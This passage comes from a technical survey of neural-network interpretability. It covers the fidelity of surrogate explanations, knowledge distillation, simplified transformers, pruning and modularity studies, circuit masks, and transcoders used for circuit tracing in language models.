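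Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned this into a theorem. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Two functions that agree on every input have the same shortest program, so a surrogate whose shortest program is shorter than the network's must differ from the network on at least one input. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because a single rare disagreement is enough to satisfy it. A surrogate can also be simpler than the network as built and still match it on every input, because the theorem only considers the shortest program equivalent to the network. A network that adds binary numbers may have many weights and still be equivalent to a few lines of code, like those that MIPS extracted, and Rudin's advice would then be to use the code instead of the network.

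Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so if a linear model can't capture their true effects, it may attribute some of those effects to race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

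Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give a minimal example of the problem. A network outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, and its surrogate outputs "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, fidelity is perfect even though the surrogate uses the wrong input. If the inputs become independent, and each is negative half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

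The COMPAS argument is harder to answer than the one about 90% agreement. Anyone who can query the network can run both models on a case and see whether they agree, but this check doesn't detect a surrogate that matches the network's output while attributing it to the wrong input.

Rudin recommends using readable models from the start. As an alternative to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, Rudin offers a rule list that is about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

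### The case for approximate explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but engineers can rely on it every day because they know where it fails. People can likewise use a surrogate to answer "what if" questions if they know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that developers of such methods had generally not tested for these limits, and that a surrogate can mislead people who don't understand them.

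Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies to Rudin. Oh thinks it inconsistent to accept readable models but reject surrogates, since both are imperfect descriptions, one of the world and the other of a network. Oh overlooks that a surrogate's errors are harder to detect. They affect only the explanation, so they can go unnoticed as long as the network performs well. When a readable model makes the decisions, its errors lead to bad decisions that people can detect and count. Oh accepts that users must know an explanation's limits, but concedes that the paper offers no way to measure them.

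The defence is strongest when people have to keep the network. Rudin's evidence that simple models can match complex ones comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns, and no known rule list could replace a language model.

Imperfect explanations can also suggest hypotheses. In a study described by Oh, Klein and colleagues trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Explanations that highlighted parts of the images drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with type 2 diabetes. This finding is based on the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks.

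In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that claims about how the world works always need outside evidence of this kind. For example, a network might predict storms from barometer readings, and a perfect surrogate would show that it uses them, even though the readings don't cause storms.

Slack and colleagues showed that surrogate explanations can also make a biased model look acceptable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists the difficulty of detecting bias as one of the critics' objections.

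### Students that could match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student (the surrogate) the same architecture as the teacher (the original network). This ruled out the obvious explanation for any disagreement between them, that the student was too simple, because the student could in principle match the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. In the main experiments, the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, not from the true labels.

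In an easy task, the teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits. A student trained on up to several hundred thousand images agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a student agreed with its 56-layer teacher on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the student's training data. The table shows results for two other datasets. Some of the teachers were ensembles of five networks.

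| Task | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The single-network students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the disagreements. The reviews have only two classes, so the calculation used for TREPAN's trees also applies here. By that calculation, the student failed to reproduce about 35% of the single network's mistakes.

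Even these agreement figures may overstate how much the students learned about their particular teachers, because two accurate models often agree when both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues compared the original teacher with students trained on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as closely as its own students did.

Using a larger student or more varied data raised the student's agreement with the teacher only slightly. Doubling the student's depth added 2 to 3 percentage points. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best way of varying the training images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips.

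The main problem was optimisation, because the students often failed to match their teachers even on the inputs they trained on. With 50,000 synthetic images in the CIFAR-100 training data, agreement on that data was 95%. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, agreement fell as low as 60%. Longer training helped only a little. For a smaller 20-layer network, agreement rose from 79% after 300 passes through the training data to 83% after 5,000.

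To find out why, the researchers started the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many inputs. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Stanton and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape with many valleys. Training moves the student downhill, so it reaches the teacher's valley only if it starts close enough. Starting the student from the teacher's untrained weights gave no improvement.

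This explanation applies to surrogates that learn by similar small steps, such as soft decision trees. It doesn't apply to linear surrogates fitted by least squares, because their loss has no separate local minima. If a soft tree has low fidelity, a better tree may therefore exist that training failed to find.

Later studies also found imperfect agreement between students and teachers, but differed on how much it matters for accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity was always below 100%, and students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilling language models made students' answers more like their teachers', but that this similarity correlated only weakly with the students' performance.

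### Simplified transformers on brackets and code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. In the test, the models had to choose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

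The transformers solved this in two steps. The first layer estimated the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer looked for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round too.

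The researchers simplified the second layer's attention. Attention gives every token a query vector and a key vector, each a list of 32 numbers. How strongly one token links to another depends on how well its query vector matches the other's key vector. The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the vectors differ most. Clustering replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as the grid method did with hidden states. A third method, one-hot attention, leaves the vectors unchanged and gives all the attention to the best-matching token.

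Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. The original remained nearly perfect on unseen patterns, but the reduced and clustered versions often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A version with eight dimensions did worse, especially at depths 11 and 12, where the original still did well. People relying on either kind of simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new inputs.

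The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the original model closely on familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. It would instead have led people to overestimate the original.

The two kinds of error have different causes. The main directions in the vectors captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which is useful because two matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them. The simplification removed the finer detail needed to tell a depth of 4 from a depth of 6. On unseen patterns, the simplified models tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one. Friedman and colleagues suggest that depths beyond 10 may also depend on directions that hardly vary in the training data, which a method fitted to that data would discard.

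One-hot attention helped because the original model's attention became too spread out at greater depths. Suppose the correct opening bracket is round and gets 40% of the attention, while several square brackets share the other 60%. The original may then predict a square bracket, but the one-hot version uses only the best match and predicts a round one. Similarly, the automata extracted in the 1990s could outperform their networks because they left out the drift in the hidden states.

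The result on unseen patterns is weaker evidence about unusual inputs than it seems. There are so many possible patterns that nearly every new sequence from the training source contains an unseen one, and the researchers report almost the same results on these sequences as on long sequences with unseen patterns. An ordinary random test set would therefore have exposed this failure. The familiar test set contained only sequences of up to 30 brackets, much shorter than those in the training data. The tests on deeper nesting are better evidence about behavior outside the training distribution.

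Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head (a unit that computes its own set of links) at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on the new languages than on Java, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was small for spaces and for keywords, which are often predictable from nearby text.

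The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement with the original model on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. These figures include only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement is an error by the simplified model. The head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires a precise match.

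The gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict the brackets. In another experiment, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The simplified models were about as faithful on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, but slightly less faithful on longer sequences. All the transformers were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

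### Shifted inputs and searches for disagreement

One remedy is to measure fidelity on inputs like those the network is likely to receive later, such as data from patients at another hospital. This is easier than testing accuracy because it needs the network's outputs but not the true answers. If the two models agree on all 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from the new source, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most about 0.3% of inputs from that source.

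A surrogate that is faithful to its network on one kind of new input may not be on another, so testing only one kind can easily mislead. A surrogate with one-hot attention passed tests on new patterns but failed on deeper nesting. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices kept its fidelity in the richest areas but lost more than half of it in the poorest.

Another option is to search for inputs on which the two models disagree. Lakkaraju and colleagues build this search into the fitting of the surrogate $s$ to the network $f$:

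$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(s(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement and $\Delta$ is the set of changes to consider. The set limits both the change to each input variable and the total change, so the search concentrates on small changes to a few variables. For each input, the method looks for the change that causes the most disagreement, then adjusts the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, it could start from $(0.2, 0.2)$ and lower only $x_2$ to −0.3. The network's answer would change and the surrogate's would not, so the adjustment would push the surrogate towards using $x_2$.

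If the average worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, the surrogate's estimate of the effect of changing one variable is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, because its predictions before and after the change can each be off by $\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.03, for example, the estimated effect on a probability would be off by at most 6 percentage points on average. This bound holds only for changes within $\Delta$. The method also finds the worst change only approximately, so the true worst-case error may be larger than the reported one.

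The researchers tested the method on data from health care, criminal justice and education. They fitted surrogates to one group, such as patients from one county, and tested them on another. The new surrogates lost less fidelity on the new group than those from LIME and other standard methods, and were at least as faithful on the original group.

More generally, if a search finds an input on which two models disagree, people can confirm the disagreement by running both models on it. But as with the drifting toy network, a search that finds no such input doesn't prove that the models always agree.

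### Fidelity for each region

A surrogate with 90% fidelity would be much more useful if people knew on which inputs it disagreed with the network. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, estimate fidelity separately for each leaf of an extracted decision tree. The obvious estimate, the share of the leaf's training examples on which the tree and the network agree, tends to be too high because the tree learner chose its splits to fit those same examples.

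They therefore set aside a third of the training data for calibration and use Venn-Abers prediction. Suppose 19 of these examples reach a leaf, and the network assigns 18 of them to class A. When a new input reaches the leaf, the share in class A becomes 19 out of 20 (95%) if the network assigns the input to class A, and 18 out of 20 (90%) if it doesn't. The leaf's interval is then 90% to 95%. With only four examples, three of them in class A, it would be 60% to 80%, so a wide interval is a sign of too little data. The full method also pools leaves with similar estimates, by fitting a curve that never falls as the tree's own estimate increases.

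Johansson and colleagues applied this to a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule blocks CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. The network was 76.4% accurate and the tree 71.8%. The intervals showed that the tree described the network very well in some regions and poorly in others. For molecules that dissolve easily in water, the tree predicted no blocking, with an interval of 96.1% to 100%. In another region the interval was 45.1% to 65.6%, so the tree predicted the network's answer little better than chance.

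On 25 other datasets, the uncalibrated trees' fidelity estimates were too high by an average of 6 percentage points. They were 19 points too high on a task of distinguishing sonar echoes from rocks and metal. After calibration, the estimates were too low by an average of less than 1 point. On every dataset, the measured fidelity fell between the average lower and upper limits of the intervals. This check covers whole datasets, so it doesn't show that each leaf's interval was right.

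The method's guarantee applies to averages over groups of inputs, so a leaf's interval can hide a failure on a small subgroup, just as an overall fidelity score can. Johansson and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that a user would know exactly how well the tree approximates the network for every instance. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, and the researchers did not test the trees on shifted data. A laboratory that moves on to a different family of molecules needs to recalibrate the tree, which it can do by running the network on the new molecules, without laboratory tests.

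## Pruning trained networks and looking for modules in them, from 2020

The surrogates described so far were new models fitted to a network or its parts. From about 2020, researchers also looked for simpler models inside the network itself. If a dense network consists of parts that each do a separate job, they could split it into those parts, or prune it by deleting the weights that a particular job doesn't need, and study what is left. What is left still uses the network's own weights, so it seems more likely to be mechanistically faithful than a tree or formula fitted from outside.

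Some researchers looked for such parts by grouping units with strong connections to each other. Others trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights or connections to keep for a given task.

### Grouping units by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which the units are points and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links between them. They divided the units into 12 groups with a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, and scored the result by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

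$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the strengths of all the links at each unit in the group. Suppose the links inside a group have a total strength of 4 and those leaving it a total of 2. Each inside link counts twice, once at each end, so the volume is $2 \times 4 + 2 = 10$ and the group adds $2/10 = 0.2$ to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves it.

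A network with a few very large weights can get a low n-cut by chance, so the researchers compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They trained some of their networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Share leaving the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Dense, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
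| Dense, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |

Before training, the dense networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. After training, every dense network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, and each of six large photograph classifiers had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100. The structure is therefore real but weak. Even in the dense network with dropout, 70% of a typical group's link strength goes to other groups, so nobody could study one group in isolation.

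The result also has exceptions. After pruning, the small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. In a forerunner of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

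Clusterability seems to come from learning and not just from the training procedure. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing and their n-cuts stayed at the starting level. With only 3,000 such images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all became more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

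It is less clear whether the groups do separate jobs. In one task, the input was two digits side by side and the correct output was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the two halves separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 below when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. But networks trained on a mixture of two unrelated tasks were no more clusterable than networks trained only on whichever of the two tasks gave more clusterable networks. The n-cut depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure what a group does.

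### Masks over single weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead define a module by its function, as the set of weights that a network needs for a particular subtask. To find a module, they freeze the trained weights and give each weight $i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. The method keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, which starts at 0.9, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At each step it draws a random mask from these probabilities, runs the masked network on the subtask and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. A penalty proportional to $\sum_i l_i$ favours deleting weights, so only useful ones should remain. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above 0.5.

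Ordinary training can't adjust a yes-or-no choice, because a tiny change in $l_i$ usually leaves the choice as it was. The method therefore first draws a value between 0 and 1,

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ sets how close $s_i$ tends to be to 0 or 1. It keeps the weight if $s_i$ is above 0.5, but works out the adjustments as if it had multiplied the weight by $s_i$. The mask itself has to be all or nothing, since a mask that could rescale weights might change the function that the network computes.

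The researchers used such masks to test whether networks reuse weights when they have to do the same thing twice. They trained networks to take four two-digit numbers and output $a + b$ and $c + d$, both modulo 100. An engineer would build one adder and use it for both sums. The researchers trained a mask on $a + b$, then deleted the weights it had kept. Accuracy on $a + b$ fell to 20% for a feedforward network and 2% for an LSTM, but they still got $c + d$ right 94% and 100% of the time, respectively, because they had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights.

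In another experiment, networks had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. So the networks used partly different weights for different operations, but whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were. This is discouraging for someone hoping to read a network as a set of reusable functions, because a full description might have to explain the same function many times.

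Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other verbs appeared in combinations. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", which the full networks could handle. In an LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. That is plausible, but the penalty removes any weight the subset doesn't need, so it could also have removed parts of a general rule that the easier commands didn't use.

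### Turning a layer into experts

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) chose different parts of a transformer's MLP layers for each input, whereas a mask keeps the same weights for every input in a task. They had noticed that most ReLU units output zero most of the time. In a fine-tuned version of T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the units.

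The method measures how often and how strongly each pair of units is active together on the training data. It then divides the layer into groups of 32 units, called experts, so that units in the same group tend to be active together. This step only reorders the units, so running all the experts gives exactly the original output. To reduce computation, a small network called a router predicts each expert's total activation from the layer's input, and the layer runs only the experts with the highest predictions.

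T5-Large has 128 experts per layer, and the table shows its accuracy when about 26 of them (20%) run for each input. The "ideal choice" columns show its accuracy when experts are selected using the units' actual activations instead of the router.

| Task | Original | Experts, router | Random groups, router | Experts, ideal choice | Random groups, ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.2% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
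| Inference between sentences | 89.5% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 81.3% | 79.0% | 75.0% | 80.8% | 80.0% |

Across models and tasks, 10 to 30% of the MLP parameters were enough to keep more than 95% of the original performance. Larger models needed a smaller share.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers are naturally divided into functional parts. The results for random groups make that conclusion less convincing. With an ideal choice of which groups to use, random groups came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on every task. Much of the result therefore comes from how few units are active at once. Grouping units that are active together helps, especially with a real router, but by at most 4 points.

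The converted model is also more useful as a faster replacement than as an explanation. The accuracies of the original and converted models on sentence inference only show that the two models agree on somewhere between 77% and 98% of examples. In a smaller model, some experts ran for more than 80% of inputs, which makes it hard to identify a specific function for them.

### Masks over a transformer's connections

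Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied masks to the connections between a transformer's parts, such as attention heads and MLPs. Each part reads the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier outputs, so it has a connection, or edge, from every earlier part. Edge Pruning gives the edge from part $j$ to part $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ and changes the input of part $i$ to

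$$\sum_{j} \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \,\big]$$

where $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the current prompt and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on an altered prompt. For example, the prompt might be "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the altered version would use different names. A deleted edge still carries a realistic signal, but one with the wrong names. Training adjusts the mask values to minimise the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit while reducing the number of edges, and finally rounds each value to 0 or 1.

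On a task of this kind, with GPT-2 Small and 200 training examples, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one at a time, reached 0.92 in about five hours with the same number of edges. Edge Pruning also found exactly the right circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The test produced two circuits, one for prompts that gave an instruction and one for prompts that gave three solved examples instead.

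| Prompt | Edges kept | Agreement with full model | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 90.0% | 79.25% | 82.0% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 91.25% | 87.25% | 89.25% |

Remarkably, fewer than 0.04% of the edges were enough for this. However, when the model and the circuits always answered true or false, the circuits failed to reproduce about 20% and 31% of the model's mistakes. The circuits are also hard to read. The researchers offer a tentative explanation for two connected attention heads and leave the rest to future work. A circuit also can't run without the full model, which supplies the signals for the deleted edges.

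Edge Pruning runs on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points produced circuits of similar size and fidelity, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only about two-thirds to four-fifths of their edges. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

A further test compared the effects of deleting the same edge from a circuit and from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, which is some evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. But the test covered only edges in the circuit, so it couldn't detect important edges the search had left out.

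### Working subnetworks in random networks

Researchers have also used masks to find working subnetworks in untrained networks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight in a random network a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and trained only the scores. A masked version of Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found a similar effect in translation. They built all the layers by applying different masks to the same random weights. With word embeddings from a trained model, the masked model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset.

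This is possible because there are so many subnetworks. There are about $10^{299}$ ways to keep half of 1,000 weights. If we treat $S$ subnetworks as independent, and each works well with probability $q$, the probability that none works well is $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a billion and $S$ is ten billion, that probability is less than 0.01%.

Training a mask is therefore a way of training a network, and a masked network that performs a task may compute something the original network never did. Drori (2026) raises this concern about circuits pruned from sparse transformers in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

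The objection is stronger against some of the evidence from masks than others. The addition experiment is fairly safe, because its main finding is that the network could still compute one sum after losing the weights for the other. Edge Pruning has less freedom than a mask over single weights, since it can't change anything inside an attention head or MLP, but it still chooses among millions of edges. A useful control would be to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and see how well the resulting circuit does.

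### Pruned weights and simpler decisions

Pruning might still make a network easier to explain, even if it doesn't uncover separate modules. Siyu Zhang tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of its weights and trained the rest further to recover accuracy. The extra training could itself change the network, so Zhang also gave an unpruned control the same training.

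| Measure | Original | Dense control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Selectivity of units | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Circuit size (share of nodes) | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of remaining weights | 22.8% | – | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity gap is how far the network's n-cut falls below that of its shuffled copies. By this measure, pruning made the weights more modular. Selectivity measures how well a unit's activation separates one class of images from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The 70% pruned model was slightly more selective than the dense control but less selective than the original, and in a second transformer pruning reduced selectivity. Zhang also examined features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express activations as combinations of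 a few features that are ideally easier to interpret. Pruning made these features less selective in both transformers.

The circuits in the table are sets of nodes, such as single MLP units, that reproduce the model's decisions about one class when every other node is held at its average value. Circuits in the pruned models contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. At equal fidelity, though, they contained slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits, so a person trying to follow a decision would have no fewer quantities to keep track of.

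The circuits did contain weights that the model relies on. Zhang pruned 70% of the model's weights without further training, then restored only the deleted weights inside a class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for that class, while restoring as many weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights returned it to 92%.

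These results cover two image classifiers, so they may not apply to language models. Zhang suggests the results arise because pruning deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas training with sparse weights can organise the computation differently. Sparse fine-tuning falls between the two because it starts from a dense model but lets the computation change as connections are removed.

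## Sparse replacements for a transformer's layers, from 2024

Pruning removes weights but keeps the network's own units, many of which are polysemantic. The alternative is to replace a layer with one whose units are easier to interpret. SymTorch's formulas were poor replacements in a language model, recovering about a third of the loss at best. From 2024, researchers instead trained replacement layers that are much wider than the originals but have only a few units active at a time.

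### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained layers of this kind, called transcoders, to stand in for a transformer's MLPs. A transcoder receives the same input $x$ as the MLP and computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

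$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the two outputs. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero for any given token.

Training a transcoder is distillation with a single MLP layer as the teacher. The transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP's outputs on the inputs the MLP receives while the model processes text. Training does not use the true next token. Unlike most student models, a transcoder is larger than its teacher. It is easier to interpret only because few of its features are active at once and people can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

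A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder describes how an MLP's output depends on its input, so researchers can use it to trace a computation through the MLP. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output weights and the later feature's input weights. Only the activation depends on the input, so researchers can use the dot products to find which earlier features might activate a later one without running the model on any text.

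Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on features from GPT-2 Small, without reading the texts that activated them. One feature had strong connections to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

They also trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, swapped them in for the MLPs, and measured how much the loss rose. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. In a blind comparison, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. They replaced only one layer at a time when measuring the loss, so the results don't show how errors in several layers would combine.

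### Cross-layer transcoders

Transformers often strengthen the same feature over several consecutive layers. Separate transcoders then produce long chains of near-duplicate features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

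$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. The researchers trained all the layers together, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output, and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output weights for every layer it writes to. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

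Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of about 21.7%, and an average of 235 active features per token.

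Swapping all the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model in which attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easier tokens probably lowered the score, and because the original's mistakes were also excluded, the test doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces them.

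Accumulating errors cause part of the difficulty. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it processes activations altered by its own earlier errors. Extracted tree policies had a similar problem when their mistakes led to situations their training data didn't cover.

### Error terms and attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model. They added an error term at each layer and token, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fixed the attention patterns, and the divisors used to rescale activations, at their values in the original model. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear, and they can draw these effects as an attribution graph, which traces the output back through the features to the words of the prompt.

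The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on its prompt, but this is not evidence that its features are right. A transcoder whose features were all zero would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the whole MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

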